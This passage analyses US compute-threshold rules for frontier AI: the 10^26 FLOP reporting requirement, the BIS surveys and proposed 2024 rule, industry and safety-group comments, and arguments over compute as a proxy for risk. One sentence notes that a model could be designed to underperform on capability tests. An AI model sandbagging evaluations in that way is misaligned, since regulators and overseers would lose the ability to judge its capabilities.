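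### The idea, the number and the wording

Outside researchers clearly helped to supply the idea of regulating AI through computing power. Hwang, Buchanan and others had published versions of it by 2020. Buchanan and several like-minded colleagues had worked in the White House since 2021, so by 2023 it didn't need a think tank to explain the idea. As far as the public record shows, though, they still lacked a way to apply it to American companies. Their main policy until then had been to restrict chip sales to China, which someone could support without wanting OpenAI to report its training runs. Matheny proposed mandatory reports under the Defense Production Act in April 2023, and the order required them in October. RAND therefore has a good claim to the reporting requirement, although White House staff may already have been considering one.

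The case that outside researchers influenced the choice of 10^26 is weaker. Officials taking RAND's technical advice had very likely seen the figure in Matheny's or Alstott's testimony. Section 4.2 of the order doesn't explain the choice, but Scharre reported that officials wanted to cover future models and not existing ones. That aim would have led them to 10^26 anyway, because it is the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute.

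This explanation makes the match between RAND's number and the order's much weaker evidence that RAND supplied the threshold. If officials working alone would have chosen 10^26 four times out of five, the match would raise the odds that the number came from RAND by only a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), even if RAND's advice was certain to lead them to it.

The four-in-five figure may be too high, because officials had other options. They could have counted chips or parameters, or used bit operations, as the Commerce Department's chip controls did. They chose a simple total of operations, as Matheny and Alstott had. But OpenAI had measured training that way since 2018, so the choice of unit is only weak evidence of RAND's influence.

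The order's other two thresholds, 10^23 operations for biology models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, are harder to trace to RAND because neither Matheny nor Alstott had proposed them in testimony. Either RAND's private drafts went well beyond what its staff told Congress, or someone else worked these figures out. Whoever set the cluster threshold seems to have started from 10^26 and calculated how fast a machine would have to be to perform that many operations in a week or two.

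The claim that RAND wrote parts of section 4 rests mainly on Politico's reporting, and RAND has acknowledged only a smaller contribution. The public texts provide little evidence of authorship. Alstott's testimony refers to "powerful AIs" and "frontier models" but never uses the order's term, "dual-use foundation model", and it has nothing like the order's requirement that a cluster's machines be "transitively connected" by a fast network. RAND staff probably did write some draft language, since Politico and RAND's own spokesperson both described written or specific contributions, but nobody outside the process can match a sentence in the order to its author. The drafts could settle the question, but the public can't request records from Biden's White House under the Presidential Records Act until January 2030, and some confidential advice may stay closed for several years after that.

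## The Commerce Department's surveys and proposed rule, 2024

The Commerce Department had until January 28, 2024, to put section 4.2 into effect. A regulation would have taken too long, so the department began with a mandatory survey. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the survey on January 26, according to the bureau's later account in the Federal Register. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.

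BIS already ran surveys of this kind under the Defense Production Act, usually to ask companies in militarily important industries about employment, production, supply chains and finances. But as the law firm Winston & Strawn pointed out, the rules for those surveys didn't require companies to report anything until BIS surveyed them. A company that BIS had failed to identify could therefore have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP without reporting it.

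### The first survey

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan on January 26 at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University. Companies would have to tell the government about models they trained with a significant amount of computing power, and about their safety testing, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). They would get 30 days to answer, and Raimondo told Reuters that she would see any refusal as a "red flag" (Shepardson, 2024).

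On January 29, the White House announced that agencies had completed every task the order had set for the first 90 days. Its fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), lists the reporting requirement as already in force. Shepardson reported the same day that the department still planned to send the surveys "soon". The January 26 date for the surveys is probably right, since it comes from a formal notice, and Raimondo may have spoken to Reuters before they went out.

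The order set no minimum level of safety for AI systems, although Ben Buchanan, by then the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. Companies had agreed on what categories of safety test to run but did not have to follow a common standard for the tests, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Will Need to Start Reporting Their Safety Tests*. Two companies could both report that they had tested for biological risks after doing very different amounts of work.

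The government has published very little about the answers. At the end of October 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* announced that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they had for that training. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024) repeats this almost word for word. In September, the law firm Wilson Sonsini had written that the first answers came from major AI developers and compute providers. Neither government statement names a company, gives the number that received or answered the survey, or mentions whether any refused. The Defense Production Act generally bars the department from publishing the answers themselves.

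It is unclear whether any company had crossed one of the thresholds. In September, months after the 30-day deadline for answering, BIS put the number of companies above the model and cluster thresholds at "between zero and 15". It also wrote that all or virtually all models in use had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Seven weeks later, the department announced that companies had reported clusters capable of training powerful models. These statements are compatible if the clusters were below the order's threshold, because a smaller cluster can train the same model more slowly. BIS may also have kept its range wide to avoid revealing what companies had told it in confidence.

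Comments that the Software & Information Industry Association later sent to BIS give some hints about the survey's questions. SIIA (2024) mentions a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, that the survey used to compare models' general performance. It also asks BIS to let companies give longer explanations about pausing development, the role of outside evaluators, and safeguards built into a product rather than the model. This suggests that the survey's questions on these subjects were fairly rigid. If so, BIS was already asking for more than the order's list, which doesn't mention pauses.

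The survey gave the government a picture of the industry at one moment. The Bureau of Industry and Security called it a "pilot survey" in its press release for the later rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Meanwhile, the department's new AI Safety Institute signed agreements with two leading developers and began testing major models before their release, so the survey was not the government's only source of information that year.

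### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

In the same week as the survey, the department proposed the cloud rule that the order had called for. According to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*, Raimondo said, "We're beginning the process of requiring U.S. cloud companies to tell us" whenever a foreign entity trains a large language model on their computers. The White House described a narrower duty, closer to the order's default conditions, that would apply only when foreign clients trained "the most powerful models".

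The proposal also included know-your-customer rules for foreign customers, which could have helped close the rental gap in the chip controls. The department combined this work with the order on foreign hackers that Trump signed in January 2021. In comments filed on April 25, the software industry group BSA (2024) treated the two orders as the basis for a single proposed rule.

The department does not appear to have issued a final rule before Biden left office, and it has not publicly explained why. Rescinding Biden's order did not by itself end the rulemaking, because the identity checks were also based on Trump's order.

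### The proposed reporting rule

BIS released its proposed rule for developers and cluster owners on September 9, 2024, and published it two days later. The public had until October 11 to comment. The rule would have required companies to report to BIS on their own instead of waiting for a survey.

BIS presented the rule as a way to keep the defense industry supplied. AI models already helped steer military aircraft, clean up radar signals and detect cyberattacks, and BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build these models, how reliable the models were, and how well their developers protected them. BIS also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

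The rule covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and nonprofits counted as companies. A developer organized abroad would have had no duty to report, even if it sold its models to Americans.

Anyone covered had to email BIS if they were carrying out one of two "applicable activities" or planned to do so within six months. The activities were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large enough computing cluster. The emails were due on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. An email sent on April 15, for example, had to include every applicable activity planned until October 15.

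The first email only had to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company had 14 days to send a revised version, and 14 more each time a revision fell short. If BIS asked for clarification, the company had seven days to respond but could ask for an extension. BIS set itself no deadline for sending the questions.

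The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, which were training activities and their security, ownership and protection of the model weights, and red-team results. BIS added any other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. In its notice, BIS attributes this last category to the order too, but section 4.2 doesn't contain it. BIS could also ask about matters outside the list, so a developer could not tell from the rule alone what it would have to disclose.

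The order had set no penalty for failing to report. Under the proposed rule, a company that failed to notify BIS could face a demand for the information, criminal prosecution or both, according to a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter on Mondaq. The maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act is a fine of $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine would be trivial for a company that could afford such a training run, but the prison term might worry its executives.

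### What BIS changed

| Subject | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biology models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Network in a cluster | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | Not specified |
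| Multiplying and then adding | Not specified | Counts as two operations |
| Fine-tuning | Not specified | Counts as training |
| Timing of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

BIS gave no reason for raising the networking speed, a change that Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) also highlighted. The increase probably affected few owners. Clusters of NVIDIA's older A100 chips commonly used 200 Gbit/s links, which would have met the order's networking condition but not the proposed one. But reaching 10^20 operations per second would have taken about 160,000 A100s, even at their faster 8-bit speed. Clusters of H100s typically used 400 Gbit/s links, so they met both networking conditions.

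The words "without sparsity" mattered more. Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, and their makers advertise double the speed for calculations that allow this. At that advertised speed, about 25,000 H100s would have reached the cluster threshold. Under the proposed rule, a cluster would have needed about 50,500, as calculated earlier for 8-bit arithmetic.

BIS also dropped the condition that all of a cluster's machines be in one data center. Owners could no longer be sure of avoiding a report by splitting the chips between two buildings, at least if a fast enough network joined them. But the new wording still referred to "data center networking", and a lawyer could have argued that this didn't cover a link between distant sites.

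BIS counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, as in the usual formula for training compute. Otherwise, a developer could have counted each pair as one operation and reported a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. BIS also left out the order's definition of a floating-point operation, which included a confusing reference to assignments.

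The rule was less clear about fine-tuning. BIS defined training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including the later stages that use human feedback. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the rule didn't specify whether a model's successive stages were one run or several. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for later training, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would cross the threshold, but neither stage would cross it alone.

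The proposed rule did not mention models trained on biological sequences, for which the order had set a lower threshold, so the developer of a protein model trained with 10^24 operations would have had nothing to report under the rule. BIS wrote that it would cover these models in a separate survey, but it gave no date or questions.

BIS did clear up one of the order's ambiguities. Its proposed rule required notice of any actual or planned training run above 10^26 operations, whether or not the model was dangerous. The longer definition of a dual-use foundation model mattered only for the questions BIS would send afterward.

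### A company planning a large run

Suppose the rule had taken effect, and a company decided on March 1 to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, starting on August 1. It already owns 30,000 H100s, whose combined 8-bit peak of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second is below the reporting threshold for clusters. The company trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the 8-bit speed. At 40 percent utilization, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and the run takes about 116 days. The table assumes that BIS sends its questions ten days after the first notice and later finds one of the answers incomplete.

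| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The company notifies BIS of the planned run |
| April 25 | BIS sends its questions |
| May 25 | The answers are due |
| June 3 | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete |
| June 17 | The revised answer is due |
| July 15 | The company sends its second notice, with the run still planned |
| August 1 | Training starts |
| October 15 | The company sends its third notice, with training under way |
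| November 25 | Training ends |
| January 15 | The company sends its fourth notice, covering the finished run |

In May, the company can describe its plans, its security and who will hold the weights, but it can't report test results for a model that doesn't exist yet. BIS could ask in October about tests on unfinished versions. If the company finishes testing in December and releases the model before Christmas, BIS might not receive the final results until February, when the answers to its January questions are due. The schedule therefore did not guarantee that the government would know models were safe before their release, which Buchanan had said it wanted.

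The company doesn't need BIS's permission to start training on August 1, even if its answers are alarming. The proposed rule did not itself restrict any of these activities, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) noted, though the information could lead to further regulation. If the company then plans no more runs or clusters of this size, it must confirm that to BIS every quarter for seven quarters. After that, it can stop until it has something new to report.

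A company with 50,000 H100s, just under the cluster threshold, could have finished the same run before it had to notify BIS. If it had decided on April 16 to start at once, training at the same speed per chip would have taken about 69 days and ended on June 24, three weeks before the next notice was due. Developers usually plan runs this expensive well in advance, so this would be rare unless a company was trying to avoid giving notice.

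### Hours of work and frequency of reports

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report. BIS expected all of them to be technology companies with plenty of resources.

Three industry groups thought the estimate was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) consulted its members and pointed out that a report would need work from the people who run the computers, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand, and handle legal matters. The Chamber wanted reports only once a year, while SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for them once or twice a year. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. None of the three groups asked BIS to abandon the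 rule.

The burden looks small, even though they may well have been right about the hours. If the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees to do the work, while spending perhaps $100 million or more on a training run. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but few of them could afford to cross either threshold.

Annual reports would also have left a gap, because each report covered only the next six months of a company's plans. If a company reported every January, BIS would get no advance notice of anything the company started between July and the following January. Reports every six months would avoid that gap, though a company could still change its plans between reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned about AI escaping human control, considered reporting less often than every six months insufficient.

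MIRI (2024) supported quarterly reports and wanted companies to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if they decided on a large run that they hadn't reported. This would have covered the company that started training on April 16. MIRI also suggested basing the interval between reports on the typical length of a large training run. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for a one-week deadline for companies to report dangerous abilities they hadn't expected.

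Industry groups had a stronger case when they asked BIS to simplify repeat reports. The Chamber couldn't tell whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA proposed that a company whose model or cluster hadn't changed should only have to confirm that the model or cluster was still operating. The proposed rule's introduction said that companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but the rule's text mentioned only companies with no applicable activities.

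### Secrecy and the scope of the questions

Both sides agreed that the reports would attract spies, because a full set would describe how each leading American developer protected its models and what those models could do. BIS proposed to receive the notices by email. SIIA objected that someone who broke into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the separate message with its password. It suggested a secure website instead, such as the one the government's cybersecurity agency used for software companies.

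SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber also wanted an explicit assurance that the reports would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would harm national defense.

MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest, comparable to the protection given to weapons designs, would cover the location of model weights and discoveries that could make AI training much more efficient. The second would let BIS share test results with other agencies such as the AI Safety Institute, and the third would let it handle harmless general information less strictly. This seems better than treating everything alike, because government experts can't assess a test for biological risks that they aren't allowed to see.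 MIRI also warned against using the need for secrecy as an excuse to collect too little information.

SIIA and CCIA wanted BIS to collect only essential information, partly because its staff might struggle to read everything companies submitted. Safety organizations wanted BIS to collect much more. Chaudhry asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including unusual results that companies might leave out of an average. For a risk as severe as a biological attack, a model that gives dangerous help once in a thousand attempts could matter. Chaudhry also wanted anonymous profiles of the testers, with their expertise and any financial ties to the developer, and a confidential way for employees to contact BIS directly.

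MIRI noted that the proposed list of subjects included nothing specific to computing clusters, even though owners had to report them. It suggested adding their location, capabilities, use and security. It also wanted the reports to cover how quickly an operator could shut a cluster down, and cited a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours. Chaudhry proposed a national registry of large collections of AI chips. Chipmakers and data centers would file reports, which BIS could check against what developers told it. Features built into the chips could later help verify their location and use, an approach related to the one Shavit had designed in 2023.

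A registry would have addressed a weakness in the proposed rule, which relied on companies to identify themselves. But it would also have covered many businesses that never train a large model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was more cautious. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), it supported the reports as BIS had proposed them and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly.

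### Comments on the thresholds

Industry groups accepted 10^26 as a starting point and focused on how companies should calculate their totals. SIIA and CCIA recommended the method that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had agreed on after the first survey. Without a common method, two companies could do the same amount of training but only one might report it. CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of activities that didn't count.

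The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, made the more basic objection that compute thresholds could miss models that performed very well with less training, while burdening open-source projects (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Omaar wanted BIS to adjust the reporting requirements for open-source models. At 10^26 operations, though, the requirements would have affected only very large open-source developers.

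MIRI agreed that training compute was an imperfect measure. By its figures, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with a tenth of the compute after about 27 months. OpenAI's new o1 model could also perform better by using more compute to answer each question, and the threshold did not count that compute. MIRI still considered training compute the best measure available, and recommended that BIS use the reports to decide when to lower or replace the threshold.

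## Whether training compute picks out dangerous models

The fullest case against compute thresholds, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, came out in July 2024, two months before BIS proposed its rule. Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and pointed out that neither the US order nor the EU's AI Act explains its choice of number. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, but researchers had found both problems in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds therefore rested on a belief that future models would bring new dangers, and nobody had shown at what size those dangers would appear.

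Hooker doubted that anyone could show that training compute picks out dangerous models. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has improved fairly regularly across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other skills improve erratically. A regulator who wants to know when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack has to predict a particular skill several years ahead, and scaling laws are least reliable for that kind of forecast.

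Heim and Koessler, whose paper replies to Hooker's, accept much of this. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so the correlation between compute and risk is weaker still. If each were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, for example, the overall correlation would be about 0.5. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and say it generally should not determine which safety measures a company must take.

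Defenders of the threshold see it as an easy first filter for deciding which models officials should examine more closely. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform harmful. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models for testing and reporting.

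A filter has to work early and at low cost, and few measures do this as well as training compute. Developers know the total before training starts, and cloud providers can check it. Capability tests can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer could design a model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better algorithms, but advised regulators not to use it yet because researchers had not agreed on how to measure it.

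Investors objected for a different reason. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press report from September 2024, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked of 10^26, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" Under the executive order, the company would have had to tell the Commerce Department about the model and could then have gone ahead and cured cancer. Horowitz's question is a better objection to rules that would delay or block a model, and California's legislature had just passed a bill with stricter duties and the same number. (The AP report mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a million times the speed at which the order made owners report a computing cluster.)

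Scott Wiener, the California senator behind that bill, defended the number as a way to exclude models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought officials had chosen it in good faith but that it was starting to become obsolete. Jernite was more concerned about widely used products, which can do a lot of harm without being especially powerful. Heim and Koessler would agree that these products need rules too, and they think most AI regulation, including rules on bias and privacy, should not depend on training compute.

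The best example in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, by Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, compares two models on a standard test of picking out objects in images, a skill with military uses such as targeting. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7, and Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. A small model trained on the right data can therefore beat a large general one at a single task. But much the same answer applies here, because the order was mostly about models with a wide range of abilities, and a government worried about targeting software would do better to regulate targeting software.

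### Better algorithms

A more serious problem is that general models also need less compute every year to reach the same performance. Hooker found that the best average score on a public leaderboard among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion.

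The eight-month halving time that MIRI gave BIS matches the estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text, and estimated how much compute a developer needed in each year to predict that text equally well. At their rate, the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model after *t* months is:

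compute needed = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take 10^25 about 27 months later (8 × log₂ 10), in January 2026. By December 2026 it would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what outsiders estimate Anthropic used for Claude 2 in 2023.

The calculation is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the tenfold drop could take 17 to 47 months. Their data also ends in 2023, before any known model had reached 10^26 FLOP.

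Newer estimates mostly fall in the same range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's estimate of a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate based on the price of running openly available models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, fell 3.22-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a much higher median of about tenfold a year, but its individual results range from 2 to 400, and it describes its method as quite unreliable.

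| Source | Improvement per year | Months until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 27 (17 to 47) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 to 40 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times, from prices | 24 (14 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10 times | 12 (5 to 40) |

Algorithmic progress may not happen at a steady rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements and found that the gains depend heavily on scale. At 2023 levels of compute, 72 percent of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If progress comes in jumps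 like these, a formula that lowered the threshold by a fixed percentage each year would be too strict when progress was slow and too lax after a breakthrough.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the biggest developers use better algorithms too. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than algorithms had. A company with a more efficient method will usually use the compute it saves to train a better model, so a new ability should appear first in a very large training run and only later in smaller ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument, noting that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. On this view, the government gets a year or two to study a dangerous ability before many others can reproduce it. That lead time is useful for a reporting rule, but it doesn't address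 later models that reach the same ability with less compute.

Policy researchers already disagreed in 2023 about whether to lower a threshold as algorithms improved or raise it to spare smaller companies. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, because society can also get better at coping with a given AI ability. For example, if AI helps defenders of computer networks more than it helps attackers, a model that was alarming in 2023 might not be in 2026.

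Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, as the EU does by setting its poverty line at 60 percent of median income. Each year, regulators would examine the models in the top 5 to 10 percent on an index of several measures. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects between 61 and 88 notable new models in 2025, so Hooker's rule would select between three and nine. The rule would never become obsolete, because it would keep selecting current models. But a developer can't know before training where a model will rank, and regulators would need information about many models that they don't regulate. The idea works better for choosing which finished models to test than for getting advance notice.

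Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that thresholds make the problem worse by giving developers another reason to use less compute. That seems true but unimportant for a reporting rule, because a developer who halves the cost of a $100 million training run already saves $50 million, and avoiding some paperwork adds very little to that.

### Distillation and fine-tuning

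In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher while staying below the EU's threshold. A student could stay below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the same way.

How much this matters depends on who trained the teacher. If one company trains both models and the teacher is above the threshold, the government knows about the teacher and can ask what else the company has made from it. If a second company trains the student on answers bought from the first, the government may know nothing about the student. If the teacher is just below the threshold, the government would receive no report on either model.

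A law could respond by counting the teacher model's computation toward the student's total. The EU's explanatory text partly does this by counting computation used to generate synthetic training data. But if a teacher took 10^26 operations to train and its developer used it to train ten students, it would be odd to count the full amount toward every student, and also odd to divide it by ten. Epoch AI raises the same question of whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that wrote its data. The EU can partly avoid this problem because its Act also lets regulators classify a model by its capabilities, while the US order had no such alternative until the Commerce Department wrote one.

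Fine-tuning adds so little compute that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still be at about half the threshold afterward, even if it had become much better at one dangerous task.

Hooker notes that operation counts also can't distinguish a model with safety training from one without it. This is a limited flaw because the order deliberately ignored safeguards that someone could remove. Heim and Koessler want developers to test large models with fine-tuning and other enhancements already applied, so that the results show what others could turn them into. This would address most of the problem for models above the threshold, but not for published models below it, which anyone can improve without reporting it.

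### Compute spent after pre-training

When Biden signed the order, pre-training made up nearly all of a language model's training compute. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind estimated that its share was 90 to 99 percent when the EU was drafting its AI Act. They wrote in 2025 that the use of pre-training compute as a simple proxy for capability had been "steadily breaking down."

The main reason was a new kind of post-training. Around September 2024, developers worked out how to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while spending on post-training stays at $2 million, so a model that would once have crossed 10^26 FLOP could end up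 close to 10^25.

A training-compute threshold can include post-training compute, as BIS's proposed definition of training did. But as MIRI told BIS, it leaves out the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. A user can get better answers by having a model write a long chain of reasoning, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Hooker cites an estimate that such techniques, applied after training, improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and the upper part of that range is above the order's threshold.

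Heim and Koessler use the same estimate and suggest setting the threshold at about a tenth of what would otherwise make sense, to leave room for future improvements. They also argue that these techniques work at least as well on large models as on small ones, and sometimes better. If every model improves fivefold, the models with the most training compute are still ahead. In mid-2024 they expected that such techniques would not let a model skip several generations.

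That expectation has held up only in part. Reasoning techniques did spread to every leading developer, but at first developers applied them mostly to mid-sized models, because experimenting on the largest ones took too much time and too many chips. As a result, ranking models by training compute gave a different order from ranking them by ability for a year or more. In practice, this mismatch undermined the 10^26 threshold more than any other weakness of compute as a proxy.

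### Splitting a run

A developer might also try to stay below the threshold by splitting a training run across several sites. This doesn't change the total number of operations, but Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is right that it makes enforcement harder. A cloud provider that hosts a tenth of a run sees only a tenth of the operations.

Splitting training compute between models can keep each one below the threshold. Two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each would both be below 10^26, although together they used 1.2 × 10^26. This would usually put the developer at a disadvantage, since neither model would be as good as one trained with the full amount. But Hooker points out that companies often combine several models in one product, and the combination can perform much better than any one of them. No US rule specified whether to add up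 the compute used to train the combined models.

Hooker raises the same question about mixture-of-experts models. If developers train the experts together, a fairly simple answer is to count the operations the chips actually perform. Counting becomes difficult when developers train several experts separately and merge them later, or when a second company continues training a published model without knowing how much compute the first company used.

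Most of these gaps are in the drafting, and a careful regulator could narrow them by adding up the compute used for all of a model's stages and parts. Heim and Koessler are also right on the broader point that, with a given algorithm, a developer can't cut training compute without making the model worse, but can easily get it to score lower on a test.

### The models above and below the threshold

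In October 2023, no known model was close to 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about a fifth of the threshold. Training Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced that December, took about half the threshold.

No model was publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations by the time Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The first in Epoch's data was Grok 3, which xAI released that February after using around 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train it. Even 200,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilization would have needed over two months to do this, so xAI had almost certainly started training the model while the order was still in force. It is not publicly known whether xAI told the Commerce Department.

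| Model | Announced | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | High precision |
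| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% | Speculative |

Some of these figures are little better than educated guesses. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch estimates compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for GPT-4.5 is too low by that much, the model was above the threshold. Epoch later suggested that GPT-4.5 had cost only slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which also suggests a total above 10^26. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month as Grok 3, so it too may have crossed the threshold before the order ended. Outsiders can't tell, which is a fair argument for making companies report their training compute.

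There is no complete count for late 2026 either. The largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has very probably passed the threshold too. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips in the company's largest training run so far. Even at the speed of H100s, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

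The best available figures for the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP are forecasts. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counted a model and its later post-trained versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. On these forecasts, a threshold meant for the next models from a handful of companies would likely cover a large part of the industry's ordinary output within a few years.

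Developers trained many of the best models with much less compute than the largest training runs used. In September 2025, Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or at most about 6 × 10^25 operations. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Over the same two and a half years, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

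More training compute has not always produced a more capable model. Josh You of Epoch said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tasks.

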